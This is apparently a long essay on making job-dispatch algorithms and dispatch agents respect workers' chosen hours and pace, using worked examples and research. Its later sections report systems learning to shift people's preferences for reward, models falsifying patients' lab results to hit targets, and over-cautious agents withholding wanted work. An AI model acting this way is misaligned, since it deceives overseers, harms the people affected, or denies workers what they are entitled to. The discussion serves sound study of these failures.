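Suppose a customer in a busy city centre orders a burrito at 12:30. The nearest courier lets the offer expire, and the next one accepts. The customer has lost less than a minute and plenty of other couriers are nearby, so the dispatcher has no good reason to send the first courier fewer offers in future. This case favours *never counting a decline*. If six couriers in a row turn the order down, the most likely explanation is that it pays too little, and the dispatcher should raise the pay.

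Suppose a pharmacy has to get an antibiotic to a patient within 40 minutes, and collecting and delivering it takes 35. Six expired offers would delay the burrito by five minutes, but here they would use up all the time for finding a courier. This case favours *paying openly for availability*. The pharmacy knows that such orders will come, though not when, so it can pay a few couriers to be on call and send these orders to them first. In return, they agree not to decline medicine runs during those hours. It's fair for a courier who doesn't answer to lose the payment, and perhaps the on-call role, but not any lunch offers.

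A dispatcher that maximises completed jobs counts the antibiotic as one delivery, so it would send two lunches instead if a courier could carry them in the same time. The medicine run is therefore not a good argument for throughput. A high acceptance rate for food orders also doesn't show that a courier will answer an urgent call. A limit on hours should still apply to urgent deliveries, since an exhausted driver in a hurry endangers everyone on the road.

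Finally, suppose a food bank uses an agent to fill ten shifts a week from a list of thirty volunteers, five of whom nearly always say yes. If the agent asks those five first, each of them works twice a week, whereas an even split would give everyone one shift every three weeks. The food bank has no money to pay for availability, and a volunteer who drops down the list just gets fewer requests, which may be a relief. But the people who find it hardest to refuse may end up doing all the work until they quit.

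This case also favours *never counting a decline*, but the agent shouldn't count a yes either when deciding whom to ask next. Limiting shifts would go too far, because a retired volunteer may love coming twice a week and harms nobody by it. The agent could instead limit its requests to one per person every two weeks, which allows fifteen requests a week for ten shifts, and let anyone sign up for more shifts without being asked. If shifts still go unfilled, the agent should tell the organisers early enough for them to recruit more people or shorten the opening hours.

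## Writing respect for chosen pace into a dispatcher's objective

A human coordinator at the food bank would understand a request to stop relying on the same five volunteers. A dispatcher like DeepRed needs a more exact instruction, because it selects assignments using only what is counted in its *objective*, the score it maximises. Designers who want it to respect chosen pace can either add a term to the objective or impose a *constraint*, a condition every assignment must meet regardless of its score.

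A constraint is usually safer than a penalty. If designers only subtract 50 cents from the score for each offer outside someone's hours, the dispatcher will send such an offer whenever the expected gain exceeds 50 cents, which could be most of the time on a busy Friday.

### Three versions of the rule

The simplest version is a *hard rule* that nobody gets offers outside the hours and other limits they have stated. Let *x*(*i*, *j*) be 1 if the dispatcher offers job *j* to person *i*, and 0 if it doesn't. Let *L*(*i*) be the set of jobs within that person's limits, which might cover areas, weights and trip lengths as well as hours. Then

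*x*(*i*, *j*) = 0 for every job *j* outside *L*(*i*)

A courier who has ruled out work after 8 pm gets no job offers at 8:05, however short of couriers the company is. But the rule doesn't cover how the dispatcher treats the courier within those limits, so it could leave them alone every evening and still put them last in the queue at lunchtime.

An *invariance condition* protects the courier's place in the queue. Let *z* stand for the facts that may affect who gets an offer: the job, where the person is, their skill and their stated preferences. Let *h* stand for the person's record of past declines, hours worked and reply speed. Then, for any two records *h* and *h*′,

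P(offer | *z*, *h*) = P(offer | *z*, *h*′)

where P(offer | *z*, *h*) means the chance of an offer given those facts. Suppose two equally skilled couriers with the same limits are waiting outside the same restaurant. One worked sixty hours last week and declined nothing, while the other worked eight and declined half of the offers. Under the condition, they have the same chance of getting the next order.

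A learned model will rarely meet this condition exactly, so designers will have to allow a small gap, and they should set it as a ratio. If ten couriers are waiting, each has about a 10% chance of an offer, so a courier would lose a tenth of their offers with a gap of only one percentage point.

The condition also has a loophole. Because *z* includes stated preferences, a dispatcher could favour people who tick every box on the availability form, which would again reward constant availability. To close the loophole, stated preferences should only determine which jobs are in *L*(*i*), not how the dispatcher ranks people who are all willing to do a job.

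The last version is a *paid commitment*. The company posts the same price *p* per on-call hour for everyone. A courier who commits to *c* hours and stays for *k* of them gets *p* × *k*, plus the usual pay for each job. If they leave early, they lose only *p* × (*c* − *k*), and their chance of ordinary offers afterwards is the same as if they had never signed up. At $6 an hour for three hours, a courier who leaves after two keeps $12 and loses $6.

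A dispatcher can follow all three at once. It would maximise the value of completed jobs minus the costs of delay and on-call pay, while obeying the hard rule and the invariance condition. People on call could get priority for the jobs they are on call for, which would be the only exception to the invariance condition.

*HCRide* applies such a constraint. It sorts a city's regions into those a driver likes, tolerates or dislikes. A trip that ends in a disliked region adds a penalty, which grows with the distance to the nearest region the driver likes. The system is designed to keep passengers' waits short and fair while holding the total penalty below a limit. In tests on data from Shenzhen and New York, it did 7.8% and 10.2% better on driver preferences than existing methods, and waiting times improved slightly.

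But the limit applies to the whole fleet, so one driver could get most of the unwelcome trips without the total exceeding it. A limit for each driver would prevent this. *HCRide* also infers preferences from the places a driver has visited most, so a driver whom the previous dispatcher kept sending to the airport might seem to like it.

### Two workers and one job

A two-person example shows the cost of the invariance condition. A accepts 95% of offers and B accepts 50%. A completed job is worth $10, and the dispatcher can ask each person once. The first decline costs $1 in delay. If both decline, the job is lost at no further cost.

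asking A first: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (0.5 × 10 − 1) = $9.70

asking B first: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.95 × 10 − 1) = $9.25

| Order of asking | Average value per job | Jobs A gets | Jobs B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A first | $9.70 | 95% | 2.5% |
| Always B first | $9.25 | 47.5% | 50% |
| Alternating | $9.475 | 71.25% | 26.25% |

A dispatcher that maximises value will always offer each job to A first. B is willing to do half of the jobs but gets only 2.5% of them, even though nobody wrote a rule against declining. Alternating who gets the first offer raises B's share to about 26% and lowers the value by 22.5 cents a job, or 2.3%.

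The number of completed jobs is the same in all three cases. A job fails only if both people decline it, which happens 2.5% of the time in either order. The 22.5 cents is therefore entirely the cost of delay, and it would fall to about 2 cents if a decline cost 10 cents instead of $1.

Alternating meets the invariance condition because B's turn comes round whatever B did last time. A is still offered more jobs, about 75% compared with B's 53%, because A is also offered the jobs B turns down. This seems fair, because B's decline affects only the job that B declined.

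The example assumes both people are free. On a busy evening A will often be out on a delivery, so the dispatcher will have to ask B anyway. B therefore loses most from a value-maximising dispatcher when work is scarce.

### Sending suitable jobs without demoting anyone

The dispatcher can do better if it knows why B declines. Suppose half the jobs are long and half are short, and B has said they will take any short job but no long ones. The dispatcher stops offering B long jobs and alternates the short ones between A and B.

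- Short jobs are worth $9.95 when A comes first and $10 when B does, an average of $9.975.
- Long jobs go only to A and are worth 0.95 × 10 = $9.50.

Respecting B's preferences doesn't lower the overall average here. The average is $9.74, which is 4 cents more than asking A first for everything, and B still gets 26% of the jobs.

Under the invariance condition, a dispatcher may learn from B's declines that B dislikes long jobs, but it may not respond by sending B fewer short ones. After B declines five long jobs in a row, the dispatcher could ask whether B would like to stop getting them. Asking is better than deciding silently, because B can correct a wrong guess only if they know about it.

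A dispatcher that guesses which trips drivers want can be efficient and still treat them unfairly. Before proposing their randomised airport queue, Castro and colleagues considered a simpler fix, in which the dispatcher would skip drivers at the front whenever it had a cheap trip, on the assumption that they were waiting for an expensive one. In their model this completed just as many trips. But they rejected it as unfair because, at Chicago's Midway airport, a driver near the front would no longer get any trips downtown, even if they lived there and accepted every trip they were offered.

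Sometimes a person's declines have no pattern. If B is tired on some days and not on others, the dispatcher has nothing to learn, and alternating does cost 22.5 cents.

There is also an argument that the invariance condition goes too far. In *Workforce Scheduling with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Besbes, Goyal and colleagues studied how a platform should allocate time slots when workers choose strategically when to work. They found that current policies don't let workers fully express which times they prefer. Letting workers express these preferences, while giving full-timers some priority over part-timers, could raise workers' effective wages without reducing the number of workers available. The researchers tested this policy in simulations based on New York ride-hailing data.

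The first half of this proposal fits well with the hard rule, but the second half breaks the invariance condition. Part-timers may also lose out even if wages rise overall. A platform might get some of the same benefit by paying workers for commitments, which a part-timer could make for a single afternoon.

### When the rules are hard to apply

The record *h* doesn't include cancellations, so a dispatcher can still prefer people who finish the jobs they accept, as long as it excuses cancellations that weren't their fault and shows them the destination before they accept.

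It should also avoid judging newcomers on very little evidence. Someone who has completed 9 of 10 jobs has the same completion rate as someone who has completed 90 of 100, but the newcomer may just have had one bad day. A standard statistical remedy is to add some imaginary jobs completed at the average rate. With 50 extra jobs at an average of 97%:

newcomer: (9 + 48.5) ÷ (10 + 50) = 95.8%

established worker: (90 + 48.5) ÷ (100 + 50) = 92.3%

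This helps part-timers too, since they take longer to build up a record.

If *urgent work* leaves time to ask only one person, asking A is worth $9.50 and asking B is worth $5. Alternating then costs $2.25 a job, ten times as much as before, because jobs now fail instead of arriving late. The company could afford to pay up to $2.25 per urgent job for a commitment that made B as dependable as A.

Clients will be tempted to call everything urgent, so the dispatcher needs a definition that doesn't depend on their description. One option is to count how many people it has time to ask:

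possible offers = (time until the deadline − time the job takes) ÷ time allowed for each reply

The antibiotic job leaves time for (40 − 35) minutes ÷ 50 seconds = 6 offers. A company could reserve on-call workers for jobs that leave time for fewer than, say, ten offers. It would have to set that threshold in advance and stop clients from inventing deadlines.

*Proxies* are facts that look neutral but reveal someone's pace, and experience is the most obvious one. A dispatcher that treats completed orders as a measure of skill will favour people who work long hours, as the Chinese logistics platform seems to have done, even if it never looks at hours. Experience can still matter, because a courier's tenth delivery probably goes better than the first. If couriers stop improving after about 50 deliveries, the dispatcher could count only the first 50, which someone working ten hours a week might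 complete in a month.

Deleting declines and hours from a model's inputs therefore isn't enough, because the model may reconstruct them from order counts, earnings or the time since someone last logged in. The invariance condition applies to the offers people get, so an auditor can test it without knowing which proxy the model uses.

*Stated preferences go out of date.* A student who rules out weekdays during term may want them in the summer. Preferences could expire after, say, three months, with a reminder beforehand. If the student doesn't answer, it makes sense to let most old limits lapse. An unwanted offer wastes less than a minute if declining carries no penalty, which is better than the student missing a job they wanted and never heard about. Limits that protect health, such as the heaviest load a courier can carry, should stay until the person changes them.

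### Equal income for each hour online

A dispatcher can meet the invariance condition and still leave some people much poorer than others through bad luck. In *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality* (Bokányi and Hannák, 2019), simulated drivers with identical skills all worked a 40-hour week, and each request went to the nearest car. The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality; it is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything. For the drivers' incomes, it reached 0.45 when there were many cars and few passengers, but fell to 0.01 when there were enough passengers for everyone.

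Bokányi and Hannák then tried a rule based on both how little each driver had earned and how close they were. Incomes became more equal in every city layout they tested, and average income didn't fall. *LLM-ODDR* (2025), a dispatcher based on a language model, also favors drivers with lower past earnings.

Giving priority to the driver with the lowest total earnings works in a simulation where everyone drives for 40 hours. In a real fleet, the driver who has earned least today may have just logged on, and the rule would put them ahead of people who have waited all morning.

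Using hourly income avoids that problem. Gupta, Yadav and colleagues (2022), in *FairFoody*, defined it for food couriers as

income rate = (*w*₁ × driving time + *w*₂ × waiting time at restaurants) ÷ time available

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the rates of pay for driving and waiting. With rates of 1 and 0.8, a courier who is available for 25 minutes, drives for 13 and waits at a restaurant for 2 has an income rate of 14.6 ÷ 25 = 0.584. The dispatcher tries to make the gap between the highest and lowest rates as small as possible, without sending anyone from too far away.

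*FairFoody* tested its dispatcher on six days of orders from three Indian cities. A dispatcher that minimised delivery time produced Gini coefficients of 0.51 to 0.56, mainly because some couriers worked in areas with more orders. *FairFoody*'s dispatcher cut these to below 0.05 and added at most 12 seconds to the average delivery.

This objective is very attractive for part-timers because it aims at equal pay per hour online. However, the simulation doesn't include couriers who decline orders. If A and B are online for the same hours, the dispatcher must ask B first for 97% of jobs to equalise their incomes. That costs 44 cents a job, nearly twice as much as alternating. It also rewards declining instead of penalising it, and A soon learns that accepting everything means being asked second.

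Equalising *offers* per hour online would avoid this. Offers that B turns down would still count, so the dispatcher would not need to send B more to make up for them.

*Gigs with Guarantees* (Nair, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) also found that *FairFoody* made couriers work 30–40% more to deliver the same orders, because it sent people from further away. In the largest city, average working time rose from 2.31 to 3.26 hours. Couriers' earnings became more equal partly because they all drove further and burned more fuel.

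Their alternative guarantees each courier a certain amount of work for every hour online and pays cash for any shortfall. If the guarantee is 25%, a courier who is online for eight hours should get two hours of work. One who gets only an hour and a half also receives pay for the missing half hour. In the same city, this reduced the Gini coefficient from 0.63 to 0.11 with no increase in average working time, although deliveries took about 46 seconds longer.

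The guarantee needs a rule for declines too, or a courier could collect it while turning everything down. Let *G* be the hours of work guaranteed, *W* the hours worked and *D* the hours that the declined jobs would have taken. A fair payment would be

hourly pay × (*G* − *W* − *D*), or nothing if this is negative

Each decline would then cost the courier at most the pay for that job and would have no effect on later offers.

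When couriers in this system log in, they also say how long they plan to stay, which helps the company predict how much work it can promise. One version turns couriers away if it can't meet the guarantee. That keeps pay up for those already working, but it takes away the freedom to choose when to work, and Seattle's ordinance would probably forbid it.

Designers may be able to choose how much equality a dispatcher aims for. *RideSkill* (2026), a ride-sharing system that uses a language model to improve its own dispatch rules, has a fairness setting that runs from 0 to 1. Raising it reduced the differences between vehicles with little loss of performance. The setting mattered less when the system also moved idle cars to busy areas, since that already reduced the differences.

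### Paying people while they wait

An *idle wage* pays drivers for all the time they are connected, including time without a passenger. The idea came up during debates on a ride-hailing bill in Chile, but the law passed in 2023 left it out. *Idle wage as a tool to regulate the relationship between ride-hailing platforms* (Fielbaum, Salas and colleagues, 2024) models its effects on drivers who prefer a certain income to an uncertain one.

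When demand is steady, the best scheme in their model pays drivers only for connected time, not per trip. Drivers accept slightly less in return for certainty, and the company doesn't mind how it pays them. But if the pool of potential drivers is large, even a small idle wage can attract so many that the company loses money.

Because demand changes during the day, a constant idle wage also attracts too many drivers at 3 pm and too few at 6 pm. In one example with a busy period and a quiet one, paying only a constant idle wage is better than paying only by the trip if drivers value a guaranteed dollar at least 36% more than an uncertain one. A mixture of the two is best until that premium reaches 72%.

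Fielbaum and colleagues suggest letting the idle wage vary by the hour, as long as it adds up to a minimum over a block of, say, eight hours. The block could be split in half with a rest in between. The minimum protects someone who works the whole block, but someone who can work only two quiet hours might earn very little.

The model also assumes that drivers accept every trip. Under that requirement, an idle wage pays drivers for a commitment they must all make as soon as they log in. Making the commitment voluntary would restore their choice, and limiting the number of places would contain the cost.

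The company would then have to decide who gets the places. Giving them to whoever applies first would reward people who watch their phones, and giving them to people with the best acceptance rates would bring back the old score. A lottery among everyone who wants a place avoids both problems.

### Paying each person the least they will accept

Taking workers' preferences into account can also reduce their pay. *Preference-aware compensation policies for crowdsourced on-demand services* (Nouli, Parmentier and Schiffer, 2025) presents an algorithm that predicts how likely a worker is to accept each open job at different rates of pay, then sets the pay to maximise the platform's profit. Workers see all the offers and are free to take one or leave without a penalty.

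In tests on New York taxi trips with simulated workers, the algorithm came about 8 percentage points closer to the best possible result than simple pay formulas when workers had weak preferences about location, and at least 20 points closer when they had strong ones. With weak preferences, every method put about 55% of workers to work, so the gain came mostly from paying them less. The simple formulas paid workers an average of at least 9 units more than the minimum they would accept, while the new algorithm paid 3.3 more.

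Another test used three groups of workers with different preferences. The algorithm did much better when the platform knew each worker's group, because it could then offer less to those who needed less persuading. People who are eager to work would therefore earn less for the same job, and they could raise their pay by declining more often, at least until the model adjusted.

The invariance condition should therefore cover pay as well as offers. When couriers keep turning down a job, the dispatcher can raise the price for everyone, so that it depends on the job and not on the courier. One of the simple formulas in the study includes a boost for jobs that are about to expire, which would suit urgent work. Raising the price for everyone would cost the platform more than Nouli and colleagues' method, but it would remove couriers' reason to hide how much they want a job.

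### What drivers asked for

Drivers have asked for something less tidy than any of these formulas. For *Algorithmic Management Reimagined For Workers and By Workers*, Zhang, Boltz and colleagues (2022) held focus groups, interviews and design sessions with 24 drivers, most of whom worked for Uber.

Several drivers wanted the app to remind them to rest, and one suggested guaranteeing a priority ride after a break. Drivers would then lose less by resting, but the priority ride would move someone else back in the queue. A milder version would hold a driver's place during the break, so that a driver who rested for twenty minutes would lose only that time.

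Drivers also wanted more control over bonuses. One compared the ideal system to ordering a pizza, with drivers choosing long trips, airport trips or late nights as toppings and Uber setting the price, which is close to a paid commitment. Others wanted to switch to an easier target partway through the week, or to earn a bonus in steps. If 50 trips earned $100, a driver who stopped at 49 would get $98 instead of nothing, and would have much less reason to keep driving while exhausted.

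Some requests conflict with the invariance condition. Drivers wanted rewards for loyalty, and one wanted Uber Pro status to be permanent. Nineteen of the 24 had been driving for more than a year, so newcomers might have answered differently. A platform could reward loyalty with cash or discounts, which don't take offers away from anyone else. Measuring loyalty in years instead of trips would also let part-timers qualify.

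Many drivers wanted to know a trip's direction and length before accepting it, but not necessarily the exact destination. One worried that showing destinations would lead drivers to avoid certain neighbourhoods in Chicago.

Drivers' tastes in trips varied too. Some preferred long trips because they could reach their target in fewer rides, while others liked short ones because they could get out and stretch. This variety allows a dispatcher to follow people's preferences and still serve everyone. But Zhang and colleagues found that it disappeared when drivers were working towards a bonus for a set number of trips, because then they all wanted short ones.

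## Training a dispatcher to respect chosen pace

A dispatcher that learns from experience has no single line of code where an engineer can write these rules. It repeats whatever behavior its training rewarded, which can include favoring workers who are constantly available.

### How a dispatcher learns

*Reinforcement learning* trains a system by trial and error, strengthening the decisions that lead to more reward. Lyft has used it everywhere it operates since late 2021. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe three ingredients:

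- The *state* is a driver's place and time, along with supply and demand nearby.
- The *action* is to serve a particular request or stay idle.
- The *reward* is what the driver earns from the trip, or zero for staying idle.

From these, Lyft's software estimates the *value* of each state, meaning what a driver there can expect to earn over the next few hours. Every few seconds it scores the possible matches and picks the set with the highest total. Leaving out a discount for later earnings,

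score = fare + (1 − *p*) × (value of the destination − value of the current place)

where *p* is the chance of a cancellation. Suppose a driver is in a place worth $80 and *p* is 10%. A $20 trip to a place worth $60 scores 20 − 18 = $2, while a $15 trip to a place worth $90 scores 15 + 9 = $24. The software then nudges its estimates towards what each match brings in. In a month of trials, this method cut the number of requests for which Lyft found no driver by 13%.

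### Where availability leaks in

A driver's chosen pace leaks into dispatch most clearly through the prediction of who will accept a trip. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a dispatcher at DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, that multiplies each match's score by the predicted chance that the trip will go ahead, which depends partly on whether the driver accepts. Suppose two equally well-placed drivers both score 0.6 before this step, and their trips have a 90% and a 60% chance of going ahead. Their final scores are 0.54 and 0.36, so the second driver would need a starting score of 0.9 to match the first.

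The system also discards matches whose chance falls below a threshold, which it adjusts as conditions change. At a threshold of 70%, the second driver wouldn't get the request even if nobody else were free. This is reasonable because a driver heading to a trip that falls through can't take another. Engineers could avoid penalising drivers for past declines by predicting acceptance only from the job, the distance and the driver's stated preferences.

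A dispatcher can also learn to favor constant availability through the value it assigns to keeping a driver online. Azagirre and colleagues give the example of two drivers who start in Oakland at 7 am. One earns $300 and the other, who may log off early, earns $150. Lyft's software assigns both the average, $225, so a driver who leaves early is not valued less for it.

To get more accurate estimates, an engineer might replace the average with a figure for each driver. *Frailty-Aware Transformer for Recurrent Survival Modeling of Driver Retention in Ride-Hailing Platforms* (2025) already models how long drivers stay with a platform, using data from Toronto. Suppose an airport trip and a suburban trip each pay $30. For a full-timer who will work all day, ending at the airport adds $20 to later earnings and ending in the suburb subtracts $20. For a part-timer about to stop, the end point doesn't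 affect later earnings. The dispatcher gets the highest total by sending the full-timer to the airport, which yields $80 (50 + 30) across both drivers, compared with $40 (10 + 30) if they swap trips. The part-timer gets the same fare either way but repeatedly ends up in the suburb.

*Proxies*, data that can indirectly reveal a driver's history of declines, are the hardest leak to close. *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach for Micro-View Order-Dispatching* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer DiDi system in which one neural network handles the whole dispatching task. The network predicts cancellations implicitly, so there is no separate acceptance model to switch off. It also uses more than 30 features, including drivers' movements while idle, and these would remain as proxies even if the history of declines were deleted.

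Training in a simulator can also introduce bias. The simulator in *Partially Observable Learning for Multi-Platform Dispatch Optimization* (2026), built from Meituan's orders, gives couriers a probability of rejecting an order. Simulated couriers never refuse because of a temporary problem such as a child's illness, so a dispatcher trained only on them may not learn that a courier who rejects many orders one week may soon accept more again.

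### A charge that rises until the rule holds

The hard rule about stated limits is easy to enforce. Lyft's software already filters out some driver-rider pairs before scoring the rest, and it could filter out offers outside a person's hours in the same way. The invariance condition is more difficult to enforce because it concerns the chance of an offer over many decisions.

Adding workers' interests to the reward doesn't guarantee it. The reward in *Triple-BERT* (2025), a dispatcher for shared rides, takes account of the platform, workers and customers, but it is a sum over all workers, so one driver's gain can cancel another's loss. The standard remedy is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a charge for breaking the rule that goes up for as long as the dispatcher breaks it:

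1. Set the charge to zero and train the dispatcher as usual.
2. Measure how far its decisions break the rule.
3. Raise the charge in proportion, or lower it if the dispatcher more than meets the rule, but never below zero.
4. Subtract the charge from the reward, train again and return to step 2.

For the two workers in the last section, asking A first is worth $9.70 a job and asking B first is worth $9.25. Under the rule, B must be asked first at least half the time, and each week the charge rises by 40 cents × (50% − B's share of first offers).

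| Week | Charge for asking A first | Value of asking A first, after the charge | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.00 | $9.70 | A |
| 2 | $0.20 | $9.50 | A |
| 3 | $0.40 | $9.30 | A |
| 4 | $0.60 | $9.10 | B |
| 5 | $0.40 | $9.30 | A |
| 6 | $0.60 | $9.10 | B |

The charge eventually fluctuates around 45 cents, the amount the dispatcher gains by putting A first. With a fixed penalty of 30 cents, or a rising charge capped at 40 cents, the dispatcher would still have put A first.

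From the third week on, B goes first half the time, so the rule holds on average. But in the weeks when A goes first, B gets only 2.5% of the jobs, which is too little work to pay rent. If the charge changed after every job instead, A and B would alternate job by job. Engineers therefore have to choose a period over which the rule must hold, and it should be short. They also need separate charges for different groups of workers, or the dispatcher could offset giving some part-timers too few jobs by giving others extra.

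To measure violations in a large network, engineers can change a courier's record in the data, keep the job and location the same, and see how much the chance of an offer changes. They also have to change proxies for declines, such as the order count, because removing only the declines would make the dispatcher look fairer than it is.

### When it pays to change people's habits

A dispatcher could meet the invariance condition and still wear people down. Suppose it learns that couriers who get a well-paid job just before they usually log off tend to stay another hour. If it starts timing well-paid jobs this way for everyone, nobody's record matters and the charge stays at zero. But after some months, people who used to finish at eight may be finishing at ten.

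Whether this tactic is profitable depends on the period over which the reward is measured. Suppose it costs $100 per courier in the first week, because the best jobs go to badly placed people, and then brings in $10 a week. Over eight weeks it loses $30, and over a year it gains $410. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for a simple class of models. If changing a person's preferences leads to a higher average reward in the long run, the best strategy over a long enough period is to change them.

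The two companies' dispatchers look only hours or minutes ahead, but that may not rule the tactic out. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed why in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. In their game, a learner gains half a point now by defecting, or a whole point in the next round by cooperating. They trained it to maximize only its score in the present round, so it should always defect, and ordinary learners nearly always did.

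Then they added an outer process that trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. These learners often cooperated, giving up reward now for more later. Learners using Q-learning, a common method, did so in three of five runs even without the outer process.

Companies run outer processes of this kind all the time. If DiDi tried twenty dispatchers in twenty cities and kept the one that had completed the most trips after three months, it would favour dispatchers that happened to make drivers stay later, even if no dispatcher planned more than ten minutes ahead.

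Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which rotates learners between environments so that none benefits from the changes it causes. It worked well in the simple games but not in a simulated news recommender, where the outer process had made users' interests drift faster and further. Lyft's trials resembled context swapping because they repeatedly turned the new method on and off in each region. If drivers' habits had slowly changed, both methods would have benefited, so the trials wouldn't have detected the change or rewarded the new method for causing it.

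Another approach changes what the dispatcher gets credit for. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) defines *delicate* parts of the world as those that are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. The paper's agent calculates its reward as if the person stayed put, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long route for 1 point. It still uses the short route if the person falls in by accident.

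For couriers, the delicate part is how much they want to work. Suppose a courier would normally be online for ten hours next week, the late-job tactic would raise that to twelve, and each hour is worth $5 to the company. An ordinary objective credits the tactic with $10. A *path-specific objective* calculates reward as if the courier worked ten hours whatever the dispatcher does, so the tactic gets no credit. If the courier decides to work twelve hours for some other reason, the dispatcher can still send jobs.

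This requires a forecast of what the courier would have done under a dispatcher that the company trusts, and Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't supply one beyond a single step. Removing the incentive also doesn't prevent side effects. With their method in the simulated news recommender, users' tastes drifted more slowly but still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some change. A dispatcher might likewise keep couriers out late simply because the good orders arrive then.

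When a courier's wishes change, the dispatcher's designers must also decide whether to judge it by the earlier wishes or the current ones. A courier might want to finish at eight in January and at ten in June. If the dispatcher is judged by the June wishes, it can be rewarded for having caused the change. But if it is judged by the January wishes, it would refuse late work even to a courier who has moved house and now prefers it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either allowed influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be useful.

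The most careful of the eight allows the system to act only in ways that every version of the person would prefer to it doing nothing. For a dispatcher, doing nothing would mean sending no offers, which is a poor baseline. A better one would be a neutral dispatcher that picks at random among nearby couriers.

Later proposals aim to preserve some foresight without the incentive. *MONA* (2025) trains an agent on immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of whether each action will help later. The overseer could approve of sending a driver towards the airport before the evening rush, but not of offering a tempting job timed to delay a driver's trip home. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences. For example, a dispatcher might be allowed to shift couriers' finishing times by at most half an hour over a year, compared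 with the neutral dispatcher.

A short planning horizon still seems the best first protection, provided the company doesn't undo it by choosing between versions of the dispatcher on long-term results. Lyft's improvement came from planning only hours ahead, so a company may lose little by planning no further ahead than that.

### Teaching a language model to offer work

A language-model agent can start from a written principle, such as this one:

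> Offer people work that fits what they have said they want. Give only real deadlines. Accept a refusal or silence without pressing, and don't let either affect later offers. If someone wants more work, offer it. If jobs remain unfilled, tell the client.

A principle leaves room for interpretation, so the next step is to write pairs of good and bad messages for the same situation.

| Situation | Preferred message | Rejected message |
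|---|---|---|
| A courier has turned down two evening shifts. A lunch shift is open in three days. | "There's a lunch shift on Thursday from 12 to 2, paying $48. If you'd like it, let me know by Wednesday evening. If not, no need to reply." | "You've passed on the last two shifts and I'd really like to keep you on the list. Can you confirm Thursday in the next ten minutes?" |
| A courier who usually works ten hours a week asks for more this weekend. | "Yes, I have Friday from 6 to 9 and Saturday from 12 to 3. You can take either or both." | "You've had a busy week, so I've left you off the weekend list to give you a proper rest." |

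A developer would need many such pairs. They could then train the model with *direct preference optimisation*, a common method that makes each preferred message more likely relative to the rejected one, while limiting how far the model moves from its original version.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that preference pairs reveal the difference in value between two options in the same situation, but not how valuable either one is. Two messages worth 5 and 3 produce the same preferences as two worth 1 and −1. A model could therefore learn the politest way to write to a courier at 11 pm without learning that it shouldn't write at all. Some pairs should include sending nothing as an option.

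The pairs should also cover whom the agent contacts, because an agent trained only on wording might write considerate messages but still send them to the same few people who always say yes.

### Do models keep their limits when they have targets?

Operators will give these agents targets, such as filling 95% of shifts, and models from 2025 and 2026 often broke other limits to meet targets. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gave models a manager's goal and a choice between an option that met the goal but harmed people and a safe option that performed worse. In one scenario, the option that raises a farm's yield injures its workers. A control set put only cheap, replaceable objects at risk, so meeting the goal was the sensible choice. In some tests, the researchers added an instruction to achieve the goal because "nothing else matters".

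| Model | Avoided harming people | Avoided it when told nothing else matters | Met the goal when only objects were at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 9% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 1% | 85% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87% | 76% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 90% | 13% |

When asked directly which option was more harmful, the models gave broadly the same answers as people, so the failures came from how they weighed the harm. The test is artificial because it forces a choice between two options, while a real dispatcher could raise the pay or tell the client that a shift is still open.

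*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) lets agents choose how to reach a target in a simulated computer system. In one of the 40 scenarios, an agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. The model Minimax M2.7 rewrote the lab results of the other 25 and labelled this a correction.

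The current version of the study covers 12 models, some from 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no serious violations in 80 runs, while GPT-5.5 committed them in 21% of runs and Grok 4.20 in 63%. AI judges scored the runs, and no humans checked the scores. When GPT-5.5 later reviewed its own 17 runs with serious violations, it called 14 of them unethical.

When the prompt described the result as desirable instead of demanding it, violations fell only from about 34% to 29% among scenarios that models completed in both versions. An operator who mentions that head office likes to see 95% of shifts filled may therefore create nearly as much pressure as one who insists on it. Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT's violation rate rose from 6% in version 5.1 to 21% in version 5.5, so a company should repeat its tests whenever it changes models.

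Neither benchmark has a model choose between couriers. A limit such as "don't write to people on their days off" is much milder than a ban on falsifying medical records, and a model might break it more easily. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) tests explicit limits under both low and high pressure, a design that would suit dispatch. A developer could give an agent one list of couriers and their days off, then make the client's messages increasingly anxious.

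Li and colleagues recommend training agents to treat limits as ruling out some strategies, rather than weighing them against success. They also want the training to include cases where a limit and a target conflict. For a dispatcher, that means training pairs in which the preferred action is to leave a shift unfilled and tell the client.

### Withholding work from people who want it

Training can also make an agent too protective. In ManagerBench, Claude Sonnet 4 was the best of the tested models at avoiding harm to people, but it gave up its goal in 87% of the cases where only objects were at risk. A dispatcher with the same tendency might stop offering evening shifts to anyone who mentions having children, or send nothing for a week to a courier who said they were tired on Monday. It would still look considerate in a review of its messages, because the review would not show the offers it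 never sent.

Learned dispatchers can fail in the same way. A dispatcher can close the gap between two couriers by giving the first fewer offers rather than giving the second more. A second rule can prevent this by applying its own rising penalty to the number of suitable jobs that go unfilled, or go to someone much further away, while a person who wants them is free.

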